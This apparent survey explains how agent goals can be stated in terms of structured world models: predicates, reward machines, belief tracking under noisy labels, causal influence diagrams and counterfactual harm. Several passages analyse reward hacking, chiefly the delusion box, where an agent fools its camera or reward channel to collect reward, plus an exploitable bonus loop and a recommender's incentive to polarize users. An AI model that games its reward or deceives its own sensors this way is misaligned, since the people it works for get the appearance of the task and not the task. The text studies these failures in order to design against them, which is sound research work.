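# Structured world models as a basis for interpretable and specifiable agent objectives

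## What is a structured world model, and why might it make goals easier to state and check?

A world model is the part of an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a software assistant, that predicts how its surroundings will change, whether or not the agent acts. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying on a podcast that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". In many current systems, the model represents the present moment as a vector, a long list of numbers whose individual entries have no assigned meaning. A structured world model instead represents it as separate objects with properties and relations, or as causal variables. Its advocates hope that people can read such a model, check it, and use its terms to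 tell an agent what to achieve.

The idea is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives in it before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks and pyramids on a tabletop using a hand-built model of them, which would now be called a structured world model. Hand-built models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Neural networks revived the idea because they could learn a model from experience. Programmers no longer had to define a block by hand, but the learned models had no labels, so programmers could not tell which numbers represented a block. Much of the work on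 structured models is an attempt to restore the labels without writing everything by hand.

The term has since spread well beyond agents. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) criticizes the use of one name for a video generator, a physics engine and a language model improvising a game. The narrower sense, in which the model's predictions depend on what the agent does, is the one that matters for objectives.

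### A robot and three drawers

A robot arm might be told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet when the top drawer is slightly open and the middle and bottom drawers are shut. Roboticists do use this kind of task. *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, includes a wooden cabinet with top, middle and bottom regions, and *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists "open the middle drawer of the cabinet" among the benchmark's tasks. *CriticHack* (2026) gave a real robot arm the same request, with an upper drawer partly open as a distractor.

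The *state* is the complete situation at one moment: how far out each drawer is, where the gripper is, how fast everything is moving. The robot never has the state itself. It has *observations*, here the images from its cameras, and it responds with *actions*, here motor commands. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a probability distribution:

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

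Given the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at time $t$, the model assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$. Because the model has no access to the true state, its $s_t$ is usually a substitute that an encoder computes from past observations and actions.

The *objective* is what the agent is set to achieve. It can be a goal condition (the middle drawer is open), a utility function, which scores whole outcomes, or a reward function, which returns a number at every step. An agent with a reward function tries to maximize the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes an early success worth more than a late one. In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute the reward from the drawer's position. On a real robot, the reward may come from a *success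 classifier*, a learned component that predicts from observations whether the robot has done the task.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. A *planner* is a procedure that searches the world model for actions that meet the objective. It might run "reach for the middle handle, grip, pull" through the model, find that the drawer is predicted to open, and send those commands to the arm. An agent can also use its world model well before it acts. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish planning with a model from learning in imagination, where the agent practises on predicted experience and learns a policy that may never use the model again. They also describe a third use, in which the model only simulates and ranks candidate behaviour, without issuing any action.

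### The same scene, described four ways

A small camera image of the scene, 64 by 64 pixels, consists of 12,288 numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. A person recognizes the cabinet in the image at once, but no single number stands for a drawer, and a change in the lighting alters nearly all the numbers.

The scene is shorter and harder to read as a vector. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. In its default size, the state combines the values of 8,192 recurrent units, which carry memory from step to step, with a set of discrete codes for the current observation. For the cabinet, the first few entries might be 0.13, −0.82 and 0.47. Training shapes these numbers so that other small networks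 can use them to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. It does not reserve an entry for the position of the middle drawer, which is probably spread over many entries that also encode the shadows and the robot's elbow.

As a table of objects and predicates, the scene might look like this:

| Object | Pulled out by | open | held by the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| top drawer | 3 cm | false | false |
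| middle drawer | 0 cm | false | false |
| bottom drawer | 0 cm | false | false |

A *predicate* is a statement about objects that is true or false in a given state, such as open(middle drawer). In this toy version, a drawer counts as open if it is at least 5 cm out, so the top drawer is not open. Predicates can also describe relations between objects. For example, above(top drawer, middle drawer) and above(middle drawer, bottom drawer) together identify the middle drawer. *LIBERO* uses Open(X) for a property and On(A, B) or In(A, B) for relations. A model's *ontology* is the full set of kinds, properties and relations it can use. The ontology above includes drawers, a gripper, distances, openness and vertical order. It does not include glasses, so the table cannot record a glass standing in the drawer's path.

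Kim (2026) describes the general form in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*. The state becomes a collection $(z_t^1, \dots, z_t^n)$ with one component per object, and the model updates each component using its last value, the objects it interacts with, and the action. Pulling the middle handle then changes the middle row and leaves the bottom row alone. Kim grants that a single vector may predict just as well, but it is difficult to inspect, intervene on or search over.

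The fourth description is a causal graph:

```
pull on handle ──┐
                 ├──> position of middle drawer ──┐
latch ───────────┘                                ├──> camera image
                                     lighting ────┘
```

An arrow means that changing the thing at its tail changes the thing at its head, but not the reverse. Releasing the latch lets a pull move the drawer, and moving the drawer changes the image. Holding a photograph of an open drawer in front of the camera also changes the image, but the drawer stays shut. The table lacks this information because it records only what is true at one moment. A model that has only watched cabinets could predict images well and still conclude from the photograph that the drawer is open. Kim states the general result that, without further assumptions or actual interventions, passive prediction does not identify what would happen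 under a different action.

### Where the structure comes from

An engineer can write the table's columns by hand, as SHRDLU's programmer did. If a camera is the only source of data, a *detector* has to fill in the cells. A detector is a learned component that extracts objects, properties or predicates from raw input. Wang and colleagues count the explicit geometry of object-based models as an advantage over opaque latent states, but these models depend on detection, tracking, and correct handling of objects that block one another from view.

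A network can also find the objects itself. In Contrastively-trained Structured World Models, the work that brought the phrase "structured world model" into use, the network discovers objects from raw observations and a graph network models their relations (*World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, 2026). Later systems divide each video frame into "slots", vectors that are each supposed to represent one object. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) examined a planning system whose slots visibly split objects into pieces and mixed them with the background. It still succeeded 85.3% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into place, compared with 84.7% for a version with clean slots. The system with messy slots relied on two additions, a reading of the robot's own body position and an extra training exercise, and without them its success rate fell to 74.7%.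 Slot quality does matter for planning performance, and the two were closely correlated (0.96) across training checkpoints of the cleaner encoder. But a high success rate is poor evidence that the parts of a "structured" state correspond to real things. Kim adds that object discovery is unreliable in cluttered scenes and with cloth or fluids, where it is unclear what the objects would be.

Causal variables raise the same difficulty. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes that structural causal models, the standard mathematical form of graphs like the one above, take their variables as given. Causal representation learning, the research programme set out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), tries to learn these variables from data. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets a demanding test, which requires that changing one learned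 variable correspond to changing one real factor and that the effects spread as they would in the world.

A language model can also supply the structure by writing a *program world model*, which is executable code that predicts the next state. For the cabinet, the code might contain a rule that if the gripper holds a handle and pulls, that drawer moves out by 2 cm unless the latch is on. Such code is also called a "code world model", but that term has a second meaning. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) released a language model of that name with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict what Python programs do line by line, including the value of each local variable after each step. It models the Python interpreter, and the rules it follows are encoded in its weights, where they are hard to read. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rightly distinguishes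 language models that do the predicting themselves from those that write code to do it.

### Inspecting, auditing and specifying

The case for structured models bundles together several claims that need different evidence.

One is that a person can *inspect* the model to see what it represents. The table is easy to inspect. Li and colleagues argue that explicit records and predicates are easier to track and verify than free-form text, and Wang and colleagues warn that in a latent vector the information about a hazard may be compressed, confused with something else, or "difficult to audit". Vectors can still be partly inspected. DreamerV3 can turn its state back into pictures, and Hafner and colleagues show predicted video running 45 frames ahead, so a person could watch the imagined drawer slide out. But the video doesn't show whether the reward predictor responds to the drawer or to something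 that happens to move with it.

Readable names can make a program seem to understand more than it does. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programs that seemed to have some grasp of happiness because they stored a symbol called HAPPINESS. He suggested renaming the key symbols to something like G1073 and seeing whether the programmer still admired the system, a test that Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes. If we rename open(middle drawer) to G1073, we are left with a detector that switches the symbol on and off and some rules that use it. The symbol's connection to the drawer, called its *grounding*, has to come from the detector and those rules.

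To *audit* a model is to find out whether it is right, which requires comparing it with the cabinet as well as reading it. An auditor checks whether open(middle drawer) is true when the drawer is open and false when it is shut, and whether pulling the handle has the predicted effect. For the top drawer, a tape measure confirms the 3 cm, so the detector is fine, but most visitors would call that drawer open. The fault, if it is one, is in the 5 cm threshold. Structure helps by breaking the audit into small questions like these. An auditor can also test an unreadable model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but a wrong prediction then gives little indication of where the error is.

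Even a careful audit covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and the agent will encounter others. Wang and colleagues point out that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A detector that is right on 99% of ordinary scenes may be wrong on most of the scenes a planner seeks out.

A designer can *specify* a goal in the model's terms by writing open(middle drawer) and giving it to the planner, or by rewarding the agent when it becomes true. If the state is a vector, nobody can write the goal down in coordinates, so the designer supplies rewards or examples and a network learns which regions of the vector space correspond to success. The written goal is shorter, and another person can dispute it. But it is no better than the model it refers to. A designer can specify a goal using a predicate whose detector nobody has audited, and the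 planner will then look for whatever makes that predicate true.

Something is *legible* if a competent person who reads it can correctly say what it does and predict what it will do next. An agent can have a legible world model and still choose its actions in a way that is not legible. DreamerV3, for example, picks its actions with a learned policy network, without looking ahead when it acts. If the drawer table replaced its vector, the policy would still be a neural network, with whatever behavior it learned in imagined practice. A planner that searches the table directly is more promising, because each step of its plan comes with a predicted state that a person can read. How well this works for long plans and large models is an empirical question.

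Sceptics have two main worries about this approach. The first is that the model's terms may not match the world, so that open(middle drawer) is true in the model while the drawer is shut. The second is that the vocabulary may omit something people care about, like the glass in the drawer's path, or use categories that people do not share.

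## How is a goal written in terms of objects and relations?

The goal open(middle drawer) is quick to write, but before a robot can act on it, a system has to judge from camera images whether the drawer is open and convert that judgement into a number for the robot to maximize. An error in either step changes what the robot aims for.

### From an image to a number

Suppose the camera delivers one image of the cabinet. A detector reads it and returns a probability for each predicate, say 0.20 for open(top), 0.93 for open(middle) and 0.04 for open(bottom). A basic system treats anything above 0.5 as true, which leaves one true predicate, open(middle). It then checks the goal formula against that list and pays 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it does not:

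$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[\,L(s_{t+1}) \models G\,]$$

$L$ is the *labelling function*, which returns the set of predicates that are true in a state, and $G$ is the goal formula. In a simulator, $L$ can look up the drawers' positions and is always correct. With a camera, $L$ is the detector.

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) built this chain from general-purpose models. A language model turned commands such as "Open both the drawer and the window" into predicates and a goal, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged when each predicate was true. The language model's goals were equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed. Using the expert's goals, a simulated robot trained on the resulting rewards opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of attempts, compared with 73% when a vision-language model instead judged success on the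 whole command at once. For putting a cube into the drawer, the success rates were 87% and 2%. Small questions about single objects seem easier to answer reliably than one large question about the task. However, the step-by-step version also rewarded the robot for partial progress, which by itself helps learning.

### Goal conditions and weighted sums

A goal condition is a formula about a single state. For the cabinet, the obvious one is

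$$G_1 = \text{open(middle)}$$

The robot can satisfy the goal by pulling the drawer out exactly 5 cm, which may be too little to take anything out. It can also pull the drawer off its runners and drop it, or open all three drawers. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) uses goals of the same kind in an alchemy game. Each goal requires one property of a flask, such as its weight, to reach a target value, and a plan scores 1 if it reaches that value and 0 otherwise.

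To protect the other drawers, a designer might write

$$G_2 = \text{open(middle)} \wedge \neg\text{open(top)} \wedge \neg\text{open(bottom)}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". This fails in an instructive way. The top drawer started 3 cm out, so the robot can push it shut or pull it to 4.9 cm without making open(top) true. The designer needs a new predicate, moved(X), which is true if drawer X is more than 1 cm from where it started:

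$$G_3 = \text{open(middle)} \wedge \neg\text{moved(top)} \wedge \neg\text{moved(bottom)}$$

The detector now has to compare the present image with an earlier one. $G_3$ still describes only one moment, so the robot may open the bottom drawer, rummage in it and push it back before opening the middle one. The robot also fails $G_3$ if a person moves the top drawer. Avoiding this requires a causal model, to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the robot.

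A weighted sum replaces the all-or-nothing test with a price for each predicate:

$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(s)$$

Each $\varphi_i(s)$ is 1 if a predicate or relation holds in state $s$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is its weight. Experiments with Atari games have used rewards built from relations in this way. In the cabinet example, suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, and at each step when the middle drawer is open the robot earns 1, minus 0.4 for each other drawer that has moved. A careful robot takes 10 steps to open the drawer and earns 10 points in the remaining 10. A hasty robot opens it in 2 steps but jolts the bottom drawer out of place, and earns 18 × 0.6 = 10.8. If the penalty is 0.5 instead, the hasty robot earns 9 and the careful one scores higher. Any choice of weights therefore determines how many saved steps make up for a jolted drawer, even though the designer probably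 never meant to decide this.

A formula can also return a graded score without hand-picked weights. Parac and Ardon estimate how close the robot is to making each predicate true, on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". If the drawer scores 0.8 and the window 0.3, "drawer and window" scores 0.3. The minimum tends to be too high, because doing two things is often harder than doing the harder one alone. This occasionally produced misleading rewards on some of their grid-world tasks.

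### Goals about a sequence of events

Linear temporal logic, a formal language that computer scientists have long used to specify how systems should behave, extends these formulas to whole sequences of states. F φ ("finally") is true if φ holds at some step, G φ ("globally") if it holds at every step, and φ U ψ ("until") if φ holds at every step before ψ first becomes true. The drawer task becomes

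$$\text{F}\,\text{open(middle)} \;\wedge\; \text{G}\,(\neg\text{moved(top)} \wedge \neg\text{moved(bottom)})$$

This rules out the rummaging but allows the robot to open the middle drawer and shut it again at once, since F requires only one moment of success. F G open(middle) instead requires the drawer to end up open and stay open. Neither version sets a deadline, limits force, or provides a learning robot with any feedback before the episode is over.

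A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, pays out along the way. It is a finite automaton with a fixed set of states $U$, a start state $u_0$, a rule $\delta_u$ that picks the next state from the current one and the predicates that are now true, and a rule $\delta_r$ that sets the payment for each move. A designer can write one directly or translate it from suitable temporal logic formulas. One for the drawer could look like this:

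| Machine state | Labels | Next state | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, handle free | held(middle) | $u_1$ | 0.1 |
| $u_1$, handle gripped | open(middle) | done | 1 |
| $u_1$, handle gripped | neither held(middle) nor open(middle) | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ or $u_1$ | moved(top) or moved(bottom) | failed | −1 |

The last row takes precedence over the others, and reaching "done" or "failed" ends the episode. In every other case, the machine stays in its current state and gives zero reward. The reward depends on what has happened so far, which ordinary reinforcement learning cannot handle. The machine state serves as a memory of that history, so the reward depends only on the current pair (world state, machine state), and the usual algorithms apply again.

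This particular machine has a bad flaw. The robot can grip the handle, let go and grip it again, earning 0.1 every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, that loop is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5, while opening the drawer is worth about 1. The standard repair is potential-based shaping, which, as Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, explain, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It gives each machine state a potential Φ, here 0.1 for $u_1$ and 0 for the rest, and replaces the flat bonus with

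$$\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

for each step from machine state $u$ to $u'$. Gripping now pays 0.099 and letting go costs 0.1. Discounted by one step, that cost is also 0.099, so the loop earns nothing.

The reward machine still lets the robot stop at 5 cm or wrench the drawer open. Under the table's rules, a robot that hooks the drawer open by the edge gets no reward until it goes back and touches the handle. The machine also stops tracking events once it reaches "done", so the robot can knock the top drawer on its way out without penalty. No reward machine can express "open the drawer exactly as many times as the light has flashed", because a reward machine is a finite automaton and cannot count beyond a fixed limit.

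A reader who checks the goal carefully for faults can find all of these. For example, the bonus loop is visible in two rows of the table.

### The delusion box

A reward that a system computes from images is, strictly, a reward for images. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what a very capable agent would do about that. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. The agent's action includes a small program $d$, and the agent observes

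$$o_t = d(o^e_t)$$

where $o^e_t$ is what the world would have shown it. For the robot, a photograph of an open middle drawer, held up to its own camera, is a crude delusion box.

Take an agent whose reward, between 0 and 1, is part of what it observes. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to display a reward of 1 is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if everything goes perfectly in worlds without a box. So the agent uses the box once

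$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and exploration can bring $p$ close to 1 if the box is really there.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not help if the goal is a test on observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for every step of delay. If the real task takes 10 steps and a faked sequence of observations takes 2, the agent prefers the fake if $p$ exceeds $2^{2-10}$, about 0.4%. An agent that wants to predict its observations also uses the delusion box, to show itself something predictable. Of the four types they considered, only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box off, because it can learn little from the box. These are informal arguments about idealized agents that no computer could run. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made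 a similar argument that AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, would find ways to control its own reward channel.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard's everyday example is a pair of dogs, or several, resting out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner cares how they are, not how things look, and has no wish for a false picture of them. Formally, the agent first uses its history $h$ of actions and observations to find the most probable model $q$ of its environment. It then averages the utility over the hidden state histories $z$ that the model considers possible:

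$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent has to guess the next value of a bit. The bit is redrawn at random every fourth step and otherwise keeps its value, so an agent that watches it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its own view of the bit. If it keeps doing so, it loses track of the bit and its average drops to 0.5, so it chooses to keep observing. Hibbard's general explanation is that an agent gets more utility when it is more certain of the state, and it has to observe to become more certain.

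The drawer robot would reason in the same way. Its model has an arrow from the photograph to the camera image but none from the photograph to the drawer. When it imagines holding up the photograph, it predicts that the camera image will show an open drawer while the drawer itself stays shut, which does not achieve the goal.

### Does this work if the state is an inference?

The agent never sees the state, so Hibbard's utility is still a function of what the agent has observed and done. Two features of the design protect it from the delusion box: the history includes the agent's own actions, and so shows that it is holding a photograph, and the model represents how images are produced. Hibbard states that a utility function without access to actions would lose this protection.

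A typical detector reports open(middle) from an image, so a good enough photograph of an open drawer gets the same report as the drawer itself. If the reward comes from that report, the robot can earn it by fooling the camera, which is the problem Ring and Orseau describe, even though its goal formula mentions only drawers. Naming objects in a goal is not enough to make the goal about them. The planner also has to score the state that its model predicts, and the model has to include the ways the camera can be fooled.

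Hibbard concedes that the examples are not a general proof, and that in a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned an accurate model has no more reason to observe its surroundings. He also concedes that the designer writes the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the description "middle drawer" must later be matched to something in the model, and there may be no match. A short companion note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model must be accurate, since an inaccurate one can lead to harm without any self-deception, as when someone models a pistol as a hair dryer.

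Another condition is that an agent should become more certain only by learning more, as Hibbard's agent does. Robots and software agents have violated this condition in experiments. An agent with a faulty rule for combining evidence can become more certain without learning anything.

### Reward machines with unreliable labels

Suppose the drawer detector wrongly reports open(middle) on 2% of images of a shut drawer, and the errors are independent. If the robot grips the handle and waits for 50 images, the chance that the machine moves to "done" by mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 64%. A single false label is enough, because the machine cannot return to an earlier state.

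Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared ways of coping with this. Their naive method takes the likeliest labels at face value. A second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for each machine state:

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\,\ell} b_t(u)\; P(\ell \mid \text{evidence at } t{+}1)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u,\ell)=u']$$

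The belief in $u'$ is the total probability of all combinations of an earlier machine state $u$ and a set of labels $\ell$ that lead to $u'$. The flaw in this calculation is that it treats each observation as independent evidence.

One test of the method used a simulated mining robot that has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but cannot tell gold from iron pyrite. If the robot gives a cell a 30% chance of holding gold, digging there $k$ times raises its belief that it has gold to $1 - 0.7^k$, which passes 97% at the tenth dig. The correct probability stays at 30%, because the cell either holds gold or it doesn't. In the test, the robot did dig repeatedly in the same place. In another test, a cleaning robot wandered around outside a kitchen it had never entered until it was nearly certain that the chores were done. Under the naive method, a simulated car drove through a traffic light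 in reverse, where it could not see the colour, because the method recorded no violation when red was less than 50% likely.

The rewards during training were correct in all of these tests, but the agents went wrong because they relied on a bad estimate of their progress. Li and colleagues' third method trains a network to estimate the machine state from the entire history, so that it can learn that a second dig adds nothing. With this method, the mining robot dug in several different cells, and agents did well in every environment. But the method needs a new network for every new machine, as well as examples with the true machine states, which came from 2,000 recorded episodes per environment in the three larger tests.

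Parac and colleagues went on to learn the machine itself from noisy labels. Their system also pays the agent according to its belief, which raises the stakes. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the payment at each step is

$$r_t = [\,b_{t+1}(\text{done}) - b_t(\text{done})\,] - [\,b_{t+1}(\text{failed}) - b_t(\text{failed})\,]$$

If the belief that the drawer task is done rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the robot earns 0.6, whatever the drawer has done.

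Parac and colleagues give an example that shows how far an accurate sensor can mislead an agent. The agent looks for coffee on a map of 108 cells, two of which have it, with a sensor that is right 99% of the time. When the sensor fires, the chance that there is coffee is only 65%, because far more cells have no coffee. If the agent then stays put and gets the same reading twice more, its belief that it has collected coffee climbs to 88% and then 96%. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the error and report that it made little practical difference, but one of their results suggests otherwise. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, their learned machine did better than a correct handwritten one, because false belief in success built up with the handwritten machine and could end episodes early.

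Otherwise, the learned machines performed about as well as handwritten ones when detections were right 90% of the time. At 80%, the agents could still learn to visit three places in order, but they began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five, because longer sequences depend on more labels being correct. The method also assumes that an outside source, such as a human supervisor, tells the agent with certainty when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

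Parac and Ardon's vision-based system tracks beliefs more carefully. It uses measured rates of false and missed detections for each predicate, and knowledge of what can follow what. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a stray "drawer open" label on a locked drawer cannot complete the task. Later labels can also lower a belief that earlier ones raised, which independent updating does not allow once the machine has entered a final state. These are the success rates on their four robot tasks:

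| Task | Labels at face value | Independent belief | Belief with error rates and preconditions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube into drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube into drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Keeping probabilities did not help by itself, and on three of the four tasks the independent method had a lower average than taking labels at face value. The improvement came from knowledge of how the detector errs and how drawers and locks work, the kind of knowledge a structured world model is meant to contain. On closing and locking, even the best method recovered less than half of the lost performance. That task depends on recognizing a closed drawer and window, which the vision-language model does least reliably, and no way of processing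 its output can recover information missing from it.

The error rates came from comparing the model's labels with the true labels on recorded episodes, so they may not hold in the unusual scenes a robot reaches when it searches for new ways to raise the probability it assigns to "done".

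## What do causal variables add to an objective?

The predicate moved(top) is true whoever moved the drawer. To penalize only the movements that the robot caused, a designer can use a *structural causal model*, which computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. For the top drawer, the rule might be

$$M = J \vee P$$

where $\vee$ means "or", $M$ is 1 if the drawer moved, $J$ is 1 if the robot jolted the cabinet, and $P$ is 1 if a person pulled the drawer. Suppose the robot jolted the cabinet and the drawer moved. The model first uses the evidence to infer whether anyone pulled. It then sets $J$ to 0, keeps $P$ as it was, and computes $M$ again. If nobody pulled, $M$ becomes 0, so the drawer moved because of the robot. If somebody did, $M$ stays at 1 and the jolt made no difference.

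This is a counterfactual question, the hardest of three kinds that the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged as a ladder. The easier two are about what tends to occur together and what happens if someone intervenes. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each step up requires stronger assumptions or more data, and the last requires a full model of the mechanisms. An ordinary world model predicts the results of actions but can't answer counterfactual questions.

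### Reading incentives off a diagram

Causal structure is useful even before anyone puts it into the objective, because it can show what an objective will encourage. A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of node: chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what it is set to maximize. Arrows into a decision node mark what the agent can observe when it chooses. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply such diagrams to a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks:

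```
posts shown ──> user's later opinions ──> clicks
     │                                      ▲
     └──────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The posts are the decision, the opinions are a chance node and the clicks are the utility. The designers want the system to suit people's interests, but not to polarize users so that their clicks become easier to predict. To test for this, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$. It exists if, for every optimal policy, some decision $d$ gives

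$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

given what the agent observes. Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ responded as though the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else responded to its actual choice. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The user's later opinions lie on such a path.

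Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then gets no extra reward for changing those opinions. The predictions must reflect the user's original opinions, so they suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time.

The same test works on the drawer robot. If the robot's reward comes from the camera image, a designer can find the delusion box by tracing a path in the causal diagram from the robot's action to a photograph held up to the camera, then to the image and the reward.

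The path test shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. It also concerns optimal policies, which training may not produce.

### Closing a route to reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world *delicate* if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. They remove any reward the agent could gain by changing those beliefs, instead of trying to reward the right ones.

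Let $Z$ be the delicate part of the state and $\bar a$ a default action. Up to a constant, the path-specific objective scores an action $a$ by

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

This is the return the agent would get if $Z$ developed as it would have under the default, but $a$ had its usual effects on everything else.

In their small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 by the long route and 10 by the short one, but a person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get through. The path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. The objective gives it no incentive to move the person, so it also has no reason to pull them out.

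The path-specific objective removes the agent's motive to change $Z$, but the agent can still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need $Z$ to be *stable*, meaning that it is unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to influence it. They tested the objective in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew fonder of whatever they saw. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because accurate recommendations keep showing people the same topics, and even random ones changed preferences a little.

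### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A path-specific objective does not measure whether anyone ends up worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparison with a default action $\bar a$. If the agent took action $a$ in context $x$ and outcome $y$ followed, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

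The sum covers the outcomes $y^*$ that the default might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The underlying model has three independent factors: half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Out of 100 patients, that gives:

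| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit is 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 either way, so an agent that maximizes recovery has no preference between them. Richens and colleagues add a penalty:

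$$V = U - \lambda h$$

With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

They report that doctors favour treatment 1, and most people would probably agree when the death rates are equal. But the penalty also applies when the rates differ. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent would still choose treatment 1 if its recovery rate fell to 71%, accepting nine more deaths per 100 patients to avoid causing ten. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means taking a side in a moral dispute about whether killing is worse than failing to save.

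The amount of harm depends just as much on the default treatment. If treatment 2 were the standard of care, treatment 1 would cause harm of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. A rival definition by Sander Beckers and colleagues can count treatment 1 as harmful for this reason even when the usual alternative is no treatment. Richens and colleagues reply that in medicine, treatment 1 would normally be called less beneficial for those patients rather than harmful.

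Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice and finds a trade that would add a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes this trade, however heavy the penalty. It prefers to resize or cancel the investment because it penalizes itself for market swings. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade only if $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her stake by 20.

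### What the data leave open

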